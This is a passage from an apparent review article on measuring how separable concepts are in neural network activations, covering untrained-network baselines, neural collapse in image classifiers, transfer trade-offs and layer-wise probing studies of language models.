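Testing on new inputs can therefore reveal that a probe has only memorized random labels, but not that it relies on cues shared by the training and test inputs. If "dreadful" appears in negative reviews in both sets, a probe can learn to detect the word and score well on reviews it has never seen. The test also doesn't show whether the network's training contributed to the score. To find that out, researchers need to compare the trained network with an untrained one.

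### Random layers can separate classes

An untrained layer can help separate classes that no line separates, such as one class at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) of a square and another at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A ReLU neuron, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, can compute $r=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$, which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other corners. The sum $x+y-2r$ is then 0 for both points of the first class and 1 for both points of the second, so a flat boundary in the three dimensions $x$, $y$ and $r$ separates them. The neuron needs no training, because almost any random neuron whose boundary passes between the corners moves the four points out of a common plane, and in three dimensions all 16 labellings of four such points are separable.

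A ReLU layer can improve linear separability only because the ReLU is nonlinear. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that a linear transformation does not improve linear separability. They also proved that the hidden layers of a larger network are more likely to improve it.

*The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues, 2021) proves a much more general result. It considers two bounded sets of inputs, finite or infinite, with every member of one at least a distance $\delta$ from every member of the other. The inputs pass through two ReLU layers with weights drawn from a normal distribution and biases (offsets) drawn from a uniform distribution between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. If both layers are wide enough, then with high probability the two sets become linearly separable,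 with a gap between them. This holds however tangled the sets are. For finite sets, the labels can also be arbitrary, including random labels, which trained image classifiers can fit too.

The width required depends mainly on the distance $\delta$ between the classes. For finite sets, the first layer's width has to grow with $(\lambda/\delta)^8$ but only with the logarithm of the number of points, so halving the distance at a fixed $\lambda$ multiplies the required width by 256. The second layer has to be wider, because its width grows as a power of the number of points, and that power rises steeply as $\delta$ shrinks. For infinite sets, the worst case needs a width exponential in the number of input dimensions, but sets close to a few low-dimensional subspaces need far less.

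In the proof, each neuron in the first layer corresponds to a random hyperplane in the input space, and it is zero on one side and positive on the other. A single hyperplane has only a modest chance of passing between a given pair of points from opposite classes, but with enough neurons, several hyperplanes pass between every such pair. For any point of class A, the sum of the neurons that are zero there is positive at every point of class B, so a single hyperplane in the layer's output space can separate that point from all of class B. Dirksen and colleagues compare class B to a planet and the points of class A to satellites orbiting it.

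Each neuron in the second layer defines a random hyperplane in this new space. For any given satellite, some of these hyperplanes separate it from the entire planet, and the corresponding neurons are positive for that satellite and zero for all of class B. The sum of these neurons over all the satellites is positive on class A and zero on class B, so the two classes are linearly separable. The second layer has to be so wide because a random hyperplane rarely passes between a satellite and the whole planet. The biases also matter, because without them every hyperplane in the first layer would pass through the origin and could never separate two points in the same direction from it.

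These bounds are far too large to predict what a random layer of 2,880 neurons would do with film reviews, and the guaranteed gap between the classes can be tiny. Dirksen and colleagues expect that the dependence on distance can be improved. But the theorem shows that two classes that a linear classifier could not separate in the input may become separable at a hidden layer without any learning, so separability there is not enough to show that the network has learned to distinguish them.

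### Experiments with untrained sentence encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained networks on real sentences. They used LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and were standard before transformers. They trained some on language modelling, translation and other tasks, and left others with random weights, including random word embeddings. They then froze the networks and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations.

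| Share of the probe's training data | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained model | Most frequent tag for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

With all the data, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the best trained one and beat the baseline that looks up each word's most frequent tag. On a harder task, with 1,327 possible tags for a word's grammatical role, the untrained network again beat the baseline, scoring 85.4% compared with 71.6%, while the best trained network scored 93.1%.

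Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recovering the identities of neighbouring words from the activations and memorizing which combinations of words go with which tag. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word, and the probes did better with activations from the untrained networks than with those from any trained network. The drop with 1% of the data also fits their explanation, because a probe that memorizes combinations needs training data that contains many of them.

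Word identity survives random layers because random embeddings give each word its own vector, and nearly all of these vectors are far apart. A wide random layer scrambles the coordinates but roughly preserves the distances between nearby inputs, which Dirksen and colleagues proved for their ReLU layers. The same word in a similar context therefore produces a similar activation. A transformer preserves word identity more directly, because the word's embedding stays in the residual stream. A probe on an untrained transformer could learn from labelled reviews that the random vector for "dreadful" goes with the negative label, and then recognize that vector in new reviews. Control tasks, which assign labels to words at random, measure how well a probe can score by this kind of memorizing.

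Accuracy can also vary between layers in an untrained network. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs, accuracy on parts of speech fell from 93.8% in the first layer to about 90% in the second. It also fell in nearly all the trained networks, so the direction of the change may come from the architecture rather than from anything they learned about grammar.

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) compares trained sentence encoders with random ones. The random encoders turn pretrained word embeddings into sentence vectors, without further training, using random projections, random LSTMs or echo state networks, which are random recurrent networks tuned to forget old inputs gradually. Wieting and Kiela trained only a linear classifier on top. On one collection of film reviews, the best random encoder reached 78.1%, against 79.7% for InferSent, an encoder trained on a large set of labelled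 sentence pairs. A plain average of the word embeddings already reached 77.3%. Across all ten tasks, the best random encoders trailed InferSent by 1.7 points on average and slightly outperformed SkipThought, which took about a month to train but used older word embeddings.

These random encoders used word embeddings trained on large amounts of text, so "dreadful" and "awful" already had similar vectors. The comparison shows how little the trained encoders added to the embeddings on these tasks, a narrower point than Zhang and Bowman's. More dimensions also helped, as Cover's theorem would suggest. On a task of sorting questions by answer type, the echo state network's accuracy rose from 87.9% with 4,096 dimensions to 92.2% with 24,576, ahead of InferSent's 90.6% at the same size.

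Wieting and Kiela also probed for particular sentence properties. The random projection was best at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, with 97.1% against 93.5% for InferSent and 79.9% for SkipThought. Training helped most where word order mattered. SkipThought detected swapped neighbouring words 69.4% of the time and the best random encoder 62.9%, while the random projection, which ignores order, was at chance. A concept that people can recognize from single words is therefore a poor test of what an encoder has learned.

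Training can teach a network something even when the untrained baseline is strong. Zhang and Bowman's best language models lost only 2 points when the probe's data was cut to 1%, while the untrained network lost 19. The trained models were also worse than the untrained network at naming neighbouring words, so they cannot have reached their higher scores by preserving word identity better. The amount of probe data can also reverse a ranking. Autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, scored slightly below the untrained network with all the data (93.1% against 93.8% in the first layer) but well above it with 1% (82.3% against 74.5%).

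### No layer adds information about the concept

It is tempting to read a rising layer curve as a sign that the network gathers more and more information about a concept. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, rules this out. Let $C$ be the concept label, $X$ the input text and $H_\ell$ all the activations at layer $\ell$, across all token positions. Mutual information, written $I$, is the number of bits by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Because a network computes each layer from the one before it,

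$$I(C;X)\ \ge\ I(C;H_1)\ \ge\ I(C;H_2)\ \ge\ \cdots$$

Processing can preserve or lose information about the label, but cannot create it. Training gives a network better ways of working out the label from a text, but the text has to contain the evidence. The chain of inequalities applies to whole layers. At a single position, such as the last token, information about the label can increase with depth as attention brings it in from earlier positions, but it can never exceed what the input contains.

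In the example of the square, the two coordinates contain the full 1 bit of information about the class, because the corner determines the label. The best linear probe on the coordinates gets only three of the four corners right. The extra neuron adds no information about the class, but it makes the label easier to read, so a linear probe can get all four right.

*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) overlooks this distinction when it describes linear probe accuracy as a measure of "the amount of class-discriminative information already encoded" in a representation. Accuracy gives only a lower limit on that amount. With two equally common classes, the activations must contain at least 0.12 bits about the label if a probe is 70% accurate, and at least 0.53 bits if it is 90% accurate. An increase from 70% to 90% therefore raises the lower limit, but the true amount may have been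 close to 1 bit throughout. The paper also says that higher accuracy indicates greater linear separability, which is correct if accuracy is measured on inputs not used to train the probe.

### Why ease of access still matters

A reasonable reply is that researchers should want to measure ease of access. Decrypting a message adds no information to it either, but it makes the message usable. Ease of access also matters within the network, because an attention head or an MLP neuron starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. It can respond directly to a concept that is linearly accessible, while a concept present only in a nonlinear form needs more processing first. Making that concept linearly accessible is therefore useful computation, and a layer curve can show where it happens.

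This reply is convincing when a concept is easier to read from the trained network than from an untrained network of the same design. Wieting and Kiela recommend such a baseline, with the same number of dimensions and the same classifier. Zhang and Bowman found that the trained models' advantage was largest with small amounts of probe data, so the comparison may be worth repeating under that condition.

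Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that how easily information can be read from a model's activations can change while the model works through a problem. They had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluate 256 nested logical expressions step by step in writing. For each step they measured manifold capacity, which is high if the "true" and "false" activations stay separable after random projection to very few dimensions. This avoids the problem that Cover's theorem poses for plain separability. For example, in gpt-oss-20b, where they repeated the experiment, 256 points in 2,880 dimensions would be separable under any labelling.

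Capacity for a step rose sharply just before the model wrote that step's result, then fell. It rose again, less strongly, when a later step depended on the result. A trained probe's accuracy did not show this pattern, because it stayed high long after the step was over. The timing fits the view that the model makes a result easy to read when the next computation depends on it, but confirming that the computation uses the result in that form would take an intervention.

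## Training experiments with image classifiers: separation, generalization and transfer

Researchers have studied class separation most closely in image classifiers, because they can retrain these networks with different labels, losses or amounts of data and compare the results. The classes they measure are usually the ones the network learned to tell apart, so the experiments show how training on a concept's labels changes the activations, and whether more separation goes with better performance. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and use networks that are small by current standards.

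### Neural collapse

A classifier often gets every training image right well before training ends. The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, can keep falling after that because it also depends on how confident the answers are. Papyan and colleagues called this last stretch the terminal phase of training and followed three network designs through it on seven image datasets. They found that four things happen together in the last hidden layer, and named the combination neural collapse:

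1. The activations of each class shrink towards a single point, the centroid.
2. The centroids spread out evenly. They all end up equally far from the overall mean, and seen from there, every pair is at the same angle, the widest that the number of classes allows. With $C$ classes, the cosine of that angle is $-1/(C-1)$, so two centroids lie on opposite sides, three are 120° apart and ten are about 96° apart.
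3. The output layer has one weight vector per class, and each comes to point in the same direction as its class's centroid.
4. The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest centroid.

### How separation develops with depth

Neural collapse describes only the last hidden layer. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, computed the neural-collapse trace (without dividing by the number of classes) at every layer. In networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, each layer multiplied the trace by about the same factor:

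$$D_\ell\approx\rho^{\ell}D_0$$

Here $D_0$ is the trace for the raw images and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. In a 20-layer network $\rho$ was 0.818, so the trace halved about every three and a half layers and fell to about 2% of its original value by the last hidden layer. The fit was very close in nine networks with 4, 8 or 20 layers, where the correlation between depth and the logarithm of the trace was between −0.997 and −1.

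This pattern appears only after long training. Before training, the trace can rise with depth, and early in training the lower layers reduce it more than the upper ones. In the 20-layer network, the pattern began to appear after about 100 passes through the training data. It disappeared when He and Su left out batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training.

He and Su also compared two networks with about the same training accuracy. The one that followed the law classified 23.85% of test images correctly, compared with 19.67% for the other. They take this as a sign that following the law is associated with better generalization. But the network that followed the law still got about three quarters of the test images wrong.

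*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) found less even change across layers than He and Su did, in three network designs. Variation within classes, relative to the spread between centroids, fell mostly in the shallow layers and then levelled off, while the angles between centroids kept growing through the whole network. The difference from He and Su's result may partly be due to the scale on which the drop is plotted. With $\rho=0.818$, the first seven layers account for about three quarters of the total drop, which looks like a steep fall and a plateau on a linear axis.

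CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, was an exception. Training did not noticeably reduce the variation within its classes, even though the networks learned to classify their training images. Parker and colleagues measured only training images, so their results don't show whether the same pattern holds for new images.

In some networks, classes start to separate only after several layers. Schilling and colleagues measured the GDV, where 0 means no separation and −1 means complete separation, on test images in 15-layer networks. Handwritten digits separated from the first layer on. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, separation did not improve rapidly in the first two layers. For CIFAR-10, photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, it did not improve rapidly in the first five layers and sometimes got worse. In each case, the rapid separation lasted about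 five layers and brought the GDV to about −0.4 for digits, −0.3 for clothing and −0.1 for CIFAR-10.

Schilling and colleagues suggest that the early layers do preparatory processing that later layers depend on. If so, a researcher who looked only at layer 4 of the CIFAR-10 network would wrongly conclude that it contributes nothing to telling the classes apart. He and Su found a steady decline on CIFAR-10 as well, using a different measure and training images, so the flat start is not a fixed property of the images.

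### A law for linear networks

Some of the theory on why each layer contributes a constant factor concerns linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves, under assumptions that include a balance condition on the weights, that within-class variance divided by between-class variance shrinks at least geometrically from layer to layer. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derived the rate of the decline from the data and the design. If $q_\ell$ is this ratio of variances at layer $\ell$, then for a wide network with $L$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons each,

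$$\frac{q_L}{q_0}\approx e^{-rL/N}$$

where $r$ depends on the data, the design and the ratio $L/N$. Doubling both depth and width therefore leaves the total reduction about the same. In an experiment with four artificial classes, trained 16-layer networks followed the predicted factor after a slower decrease in the first layers.

The derivation assumes that all pairs of inputs from the same class are equally similar, and so are all pairs from different classes. Real images don't satisfy this, and Gawade and colleagues state that the law does not hold for general sampled data. The assumption also means the centroids are evenly spread from the start, so the law describes only how variation within classes shrinks.

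A linear layer cannot make classes more linearly separable, but it can reduce the ratio of within-class to between-class variance by stretching the space along the line between the centroids. Stretching the two clouds in 1,000 dimensions tenfold along that line reduces the ratio from 111 to 1.2, but the best classifier is still right 99.9% of the time and the neural-collapse trace doesn't change. This fits He and Su's remark that linear transformations leave their measure roughly unchanged and that their law needs the nonlinear steps. The two laws therefore describe different quantities, and a proof of the law for linear networks does not explain He and Su's law.

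### Collapse on random labels

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) explains why training tends to end in neural collapse. It treats the last hidden layer's activations as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any activation for any image. Training then minimizes the loss plus a penalty on large activations and weights.

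In this model, the best solution shrinks each class to a single point. The loss is a convex function of the activation, so replacing a class's differing activations with their average cannot increase the total loss. It also reduces the penalty, because the squared length of the average is smaller than the average squared length of the activations. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for equally large classes and more dimensions than classes, every minimum also has evenly spread centroids, and that ordinary training methods can reach such a minimum without getting stuck elsewhere.

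This argument doesn't depend on what the images show, so it should also apply to meaningless labels if the network is large enough to fit them. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and training networks of different widths. Networks that were wide enough memorized all the labels, and their activations collapsed. Wider networks made fewer training errors and showed stronger collapse.

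In a collapsed network of this kind, images of a frog, a truck and a ship with the same random label end up at almost the same point, while frogs with other labels end up far away. The images in a class share no concept, yet each class forms a tight cluster far from the others, which is a stronger condition than linear separability. The distance ratio, the class separation index and nearest-centroid accuracy would all indicate almost complete separation on the training images.

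Even a label-shuffling test would give a very low p-value, because training has linked the activations to these particular labels. The problem would show up only in tests on new images.

### Training images and new images

Even with correct labels, collapse on the training images is weak evidence of how well a network generalizes. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on correctly labelled images with three optimization methods. All the networks showed collapse, but their test accuracies differed notably.

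Papyan and colleagues proposed that collapse helps networks generalize. In their experiments, test accuracy rose during the terminal phase in 18 of 21 networks and fell in the other three, two of which were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. But collapse may not have caused the rise, because further training also changes networks in other ways.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured collapse separately on training and test images. They trained several network designs on five datasets until the training loss was close to zero. In most cases, the variation within classes became very small on the training images, but in all cases it remained much larger on the test images.

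Collapse on training images and collapse on test images can change in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, each class's activations clustered more tightly on test images but less tightly on training images. A researcher who ranked these networks by class separation on training images would get the order wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether test images would eventually collapse. AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an interview about follow-up work by Papyan's group, reports that they do, but much more slowly. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Hui and colleagues call it collapse only if the variation disappears in the limit of endless training, for a training set of any size, which no finite experiment can settle. But they have a good argument against the strongest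 version of the claim. If every new image moved to the centroid of its correct class, a network trained on only ten images could classify everything as well as possible.

Complete collapse on new images would also make a network useless for many other tasks. Suppose a network learns to tell animals from objects, with five kinds of each, and maps every image to one of two points. Its activations no longer distinguish a cat from a dog, so a classifier that uses them can identify the kind correctly for at most 20% of images.

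Hui and colleagues trained a network to tell four kinds of animals from four kinds of vehicles, saved copies at different stages, and then retrained each copy to recognize all eight kinds. Copies with more collapse did worse after retraining. The copies also differed in how long they had originally trained, so collapse may not have been the only cause.

### More separation, less transfer

Kornblith and colleagues studied the effect on other tasks in much more detail. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks per loss. One loss was softmax cross-entropy, the standard choice. The others modify or replace it, for example by penalizing large outputs (logit penalty) or by using only the angle between an activation and each class's weight vector (cosine softmax).

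Kornblith and colleagues then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer's activations to classify images from eight other collections. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and three of these collections, ordered by the class separation index $R^2$ on ImageNet.

| Training loss | Separation index $R^2$ | ImageNet | Food | Car models | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
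| Softmax | 0.349 | 77.0% | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6% | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9% | 73.4% | 56.1% | 92.5% |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5% | 72.6% | 54.7% | 92.6% |
| Logit normalization | 0.517 | 77.8% | 66.3% | 45.4% | 92.0% |
| Extra penalty on final-layer weights | 0.572 | 77.7% | 70.6% | 50.3% | 92.4% |
| Logit penalty | 0.601 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
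| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2% | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Every alternative loss separated the ImageNet classes more than softmax did, and all but squared error gave significantly higher ImageNet accuracy. But cosine softmax, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, lowered accuracy on car models by 23.6 points. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

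The losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of cosine softmax. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but increased $R^2$ from 0.562 to 0.770 and reduced accuracy on car models from 45.1% to 25.7%. At a temperature of 0.01, $R^2$ was only 0.236 and ImageNet accuracy fell to 74.9%, but accuracy on car models was 62.9%, higher than for any loss in the table. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between losses, although temperature may affect more than separation.

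This is probably because training for high separation removes differences between images of the same class. A network can recognize a sports car without identifying its model, and pulling the activations for all sports cars towards one point makes the car models harder to tell apart.

This loss of detail mainly affected the last layers. Networks trained with different losses had similar activations through roughly the first two thirds of their depth. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained whole networks on the new tasks, the choice of loss mattered much less, and both softmax and cosine softmax reached 91.3% on car models. A network's earlier layers may therefore be useful for a task even when a linear classifier on its last hidden layer performs poorly.

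More separation helped when the new task had the same classes as the original task. Kornblith and colleagues retrained only the output layer on 40,000 ImageNet images that were not used to train the networks, and the networks with more separation did better. Pet breed classification fits this pattern too. Of the 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, and the losses with slightly more separation than softmax did slightly better on this task.

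Ben-Shaul and Dekel likewise tested on the classes used in training. They added a loss term that pulls middle-layer activations towards their class centroids. On STL-10, another collection of photographs, this raised test accuracy from 54.1% to 56.7%.

In these experiments, representations with more class separation fit one set of classes more closely but kept less detail within them. Separation did not reliably predict accuracy even on those classes, because squared error had by far the highest separation but was barely more accurate than softmax.

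### From image classifiers to language models

A language model originally learns to predict tokens, without labels marking film reviews as positive or negative. If the activations of positive and negative reviews separate, it cannot be because training directly rewarded the model for fitting those labels. The separation may come from the words themselves or from the architecture, or the model may have learned the distinction because it helps predict text.

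Separation can increase with depth even in a network trained without labels. Schilling and colleagues trained a deep belief network, an older design that learns to model its inputs one layer at a time, on unlabelled images of handwritten digits. Separation between the ten digits increased over about the first 30 layers, then slowly declined. Images of the same digit look alike, so the network may have learned similarities of shape without learning anything about numbers.

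Full neural collapse is unlikely in a language model that sees most of its training text only once. Hui and colleagues point out that models trained for less than one pass through their data do not collapse, because they never fit the training set perfectly. They add that such models can still perform as well as those that do. He and Su's law did not appear to hold for BERT. They suggest that this may be because BERT's layers learn features of individual tokens rather than whole sentences.

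Fine-tuning a language model on a concept's labels makes its training much more like an image classifier's. Ben-Shaul and Dekel fine-tuned BERT on four sentence-classification tasks, including sentiment. The nearest class centroid matched the network's answer more often in deeper layers, as in their image classifiers. Networks can collapse even on random labels, so separation on the fine-tuning texts is weak evidence that the model has learned the concept. Separation on new texts is better evidence, though shared surface cues can also produce it.

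Low separation is also hard to interpret in a language model, because the same activations have to support predictions that depend on topic, grammar, tone and much else. When a researcher measures separation by sentiment, variation in these other properties counts as spread within the classes. A low score may therefore reflect how much else the activations represent, just as the least separated ImageNet networks kept the most detail for other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues limit their conclusions to supervised classification, so this remains a hypothesis for language models.

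## Layer-by-layer observation of pretrained models

In most studies of activations in language models, researchers run labelled texts through an unmodified model, then record and compare the activations. They can repeat this on dozens of models with little compute. But they can't vary what a model has learned, so they have to rule out other explanations through their choice of texts and measures.

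### Separation as a diagnostic

Ponde and colleagues propose checking separation before using a model on a new kind of input. Their case is strongest for image classifiers. They took two networks trained on ImageNet and compared each picture's activations with the average for its class. Pictures of cats, dogs and cars, which are ImageNet classes, stayed close to their class averages. Pictures of rangoli (a South Asian floor decoration) and microscope images, which are not ImageNet classes, varied much more.

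The networks' predictions were consistent with this. The five most commonly predicted labels covered 89% to 99% of the pictures in each familiar class, but only 37% to 63% of the rangoli and microscope images. Turkish road scenes also differed measurably from the average for Indian ones. This kind of check needs no new training and could detect when a network is receiving unfamiliar inputs, although a change of camera could trigger it as easily as a new country.

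The check can also miss differences. Sleeping and standing cats produced nearly identical results, but the measure adds up all 2,048 or 1,280 dimensions, so the networks may still distinguish the two.

For language models, Ponde and colleagues compared three pairs of classes, ordered from the most to the least distinct for a human reader. Besides the distance ratio, they measured how differently the two classes spread:

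$$\tilde F=\frac{\|\Sigma_A-\Sigma_B\|_F}{\tfrac12\left(\|\Sigma_A\|_F+\|\Sigma_B\|_F\right)}$$

The norm here is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $\tilde F$ is 0 if the classes have the same covariance matrix, so it can reveal classes that share a centroid but differ in spread.

| Pair of classes | Distance ratio, gpt-oss-20b | Distance ratio, BERT | $\tilde F$, gpt-oss-20b | $\tilde F$, BERT |
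|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 | 1.238 | 1.267 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 | 1.268 | 1.195 |
| Hateful and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 | 0.416 | 0.492 |

They conclude that separation weakens as a distinction becomes less clear to people. The first two rows give little support for this. In BERT, the distance ratio is slightly higher for the two computing fields than for computer science and Shakespeare, and in gpt-oss-20b the same is true of $\tilde F$. The only consistent contrast is between the academic pairs and the tweets.

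### Topic and style

Topic and style could explain that contrast just as well. Information security and the theory of computation use different words. A typical sentence about the first is "Asymmetric encryption uses a public-private key pair", while one about the second mentions finite automata. Shakespeare differs from a computing textbook in vocabulary, grammar and century. The hateful tweets and the others, however, come from the same platform and election, and name the same candidates.

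Ponde and colleagues chose a single collection of tweets so that any difference would reflect hatred and not the topic or the platform. This is a good control, but the academic pairs lack it. If topic and style accounted for most of the distance between activations, the ratio would fall from the academic pairs to the tweets even if both models represented hatred well. A fairer comparison would add a clear-cut distinction within one topic and style, such as true and false sentences about the same cities. If that pair also had a ratio near 1, ambiguity could not explain it.

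A further analysis splits the statistical divergence between two classes into a part due to their centroids and a part due to their covariances. For the tweets, the covariances account for 93% to 94% of the divergence, which Ponde and colleagues take as confirmation that the centroids contribute essentially nothing. But chance alone would give almost the same share. Without a correction for small samples, two sets of 100 points drawn from the same normal distribution in 50 dimensions, the dimensionality used in this analysis, have an expected covariance share of about 96%. This is because each covariance matrix has 1,275 separate entries, far too many to estimate well from 100 tweets.

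The prompting test has a different weakness. Putting "Classify this text as hate speech or not hate speech:" before each tweet lowered $\tilde F$ in gpt-oss-20b from 0.416 to 0.389. Ponde and colleagues suggest that an identical prompt moves all the activations towards a shared region. But they averaged over the words of the tweet, whereas a model writes its answer after the last word. If gpt-oss-20b classifies the tweet internally, the obvious place to look for that classification is the position just before the answer. They also don't report how accurately the model classifies these tweets when prompted, so it is unclear whether the model had formed a classification that the test could detect.

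They call their results indicative, not conclusive. The limits they list include small samples, a single source of tweets, one prompt per pair and the restriction to the final layer. A ratio near 1 also does not rule out a readable distinction, as with the two clouds in 1,000 dimensions. Averaging over tokens and looking only at the final layer could have hidden a signal that other studies would have detected.

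### Signals in a few strong tokens

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, studied how a concept's signal is distributed within an input. They used texts and images in which people had marked the parts that belong to each concept. An image transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats them as tokens. For each concept, they estimated a direction in activation space and scored every token by its dot product with that direction.

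Most tokens that belonged to a concept were hard to tell apart from background tokens by their scores. In a collection of images labelled by material and surface, only about 40% of a concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept, even at the best layer. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that level. So Goldberg and colleagues tried a rule that counts the concept as present if the image's highest-scoring token passes a threshold.

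The table compares the F1 scores of this rule and three alternatives in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of occurrences a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

| Method | Photographs (COCO) | Argumentative essays (PERSUADE) | Emotional texts (GoEmotions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Average over tokens | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
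| Last token | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Asking the model | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

These gaps are much larger than those Agarwal found between pooling rules, though the two studies use different scores and different concepts. The rule worked best when only the top 5% to 10% of a concept's tokens passed the threshold. Lowering the threshold captured more of the concept's tokens but also included too much background.

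Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention heads that look for a concept's direction and write along the same direction. Such a head gives every token a weighted average of all the tokens' scores. A token that already scores high gives more weight to other high-scoring tokens, so it receives a larger addition. In an idealized model of such a head, the gap $\Delta$ between two tokens grows from one layer to the next:

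$$\Delta_{\ell+1}=(1+\lambda\gamma V_\ell)\,\Delta_\ell$$

Here $\gamma$ is how strongly the head attends to the direction, $\lambda$ is how strongly it writes along it, and $V_\ell$ is the attention-weighted variance of the scores. All three are positive, so every gap widens. If the skew of the scores meets a certain condition, the gaps among the highest-scoring tokens widen fastest. In real models, the highest-scoring tokens stood out less after heads of this type were removed than after random heads were removed. The theory does not explain where the first differences between tokens come from.

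Averaging may have hidden this kind of signal in the hateful tweets. Goldberg and colleagues' rule would be easy to try on hate speech, which they did not study.

Their results also show the opposite mistake. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the tokens for the dog scored fairly high for "person", although nobody is in the picture. The activations did better than the model's own answers on all three collections in the table, which might mean that the model fails to use information it has. But the comparison is uneven, because the activation methods used labelled data to choose a layer and a threshold, while the model was questioned without such help.

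### Curves with several peaks

Goldberg and colleagues cite earlier findings that concepts are often easiest to separate in the middle layers and can become harder to separate near the end. Di Palma and colleagues found the same for sentiment. A plausible reason is that the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token, which may not depend on the concept. But Henry found that separation for credibility in GPT-2-XL peaks at layer 45 of 48.

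Henry's study is the broadest of its kind, covering seven concepts in 35 models. The current version, from August 2026, corrects the first, published three months earlier, and the corrections are as informative as the findings. Henry finds the peaks in the separation curve and divides the model's depth into zones at the valleys between them. On average, a concept has 2.20 zones per model.

That number depends on what counts as a peak. In GPT-2-XL, the seven concepts have seven zones in total if a peak has to stand out by 10% of the curve's maximum, and ten if 0.5% is enough. The zones also cover every layer by construction, and the one for causation in GPT-2-XL spans the whole network. Saying that a layer belongs to a concept's zone is therefore uninformative, and only the positions and heights of the peaks can be informative.

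Before running the full analysis, Henry published seven predictions, and the current version confirms none of them. The most practical prediction was that removing a concept's direction in the middle of a zone would suppress the concept most, with the least damage to everything else. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the choice among later layers made little difference, and the damage was smallest in the late layers, so the best place to intervene was after the zone. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models, but the curves have not been shown to predict which of these two patterns a given model will follow.

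Another prediction was that concepts reach their peaks in a similar order in different models. The first version reported a median rank correlation of 0.473 with the average order, and the correlation was positive in all 26 models. The second version reports a median of 0.05, with positive correlations in 17 of 29 models. With the same data, the median rises to 0.43 if a concept's main peak is defined as the tallest one instead of the one with the highest combined score for prominence, width and coherence. Neither definition is obviously right, so it remains unclear whether there is a common order.

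Some individual curves changed just as much. In the first version, credibility in GPT-2-XL peaked at layer 29. With the full 250 pairs of texts, it peaks at layer 45, and a second peak for causation has disappeared. Anyone who used the first curve to choose a layer for an experiment would have been 16 layers off the corrected peak. Confidence intervals on the curves would have shown how stable the peaks were. Henry also withdrew the claim that a concept changes abruptly from one form to another between its peaks.

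The text pairs can contrast the wrong things, which no measure of separation can detect. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the pairs, which were supposed to contrast the presence of a concept with its absence. In a follow-up study with a larger set of pairs from several models, human raters judged a sample, and none of the ten pairs for moral valence made this contrast cleanly. The texts meant to lack moral valence expressed the opposite moral judgement. A curve for such pairs shows where the model under study separates good from bad, not where it separates moral from non-moral texts. Henry points out that a probe separates opposites perfectly, so only people who read the pairs can catch the error.

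### What the ablations measured

Henry intervened on the models, but mostly measured the effect on separation rather than on behaviour. In Pythia-1.4B, removing the direction for temporal order reduced separation by 46.5% at the shallow peak and 77.5% at the deep one. These figures measure only the geometry of the model's activations, so they don't establish that the model depends on the direction.

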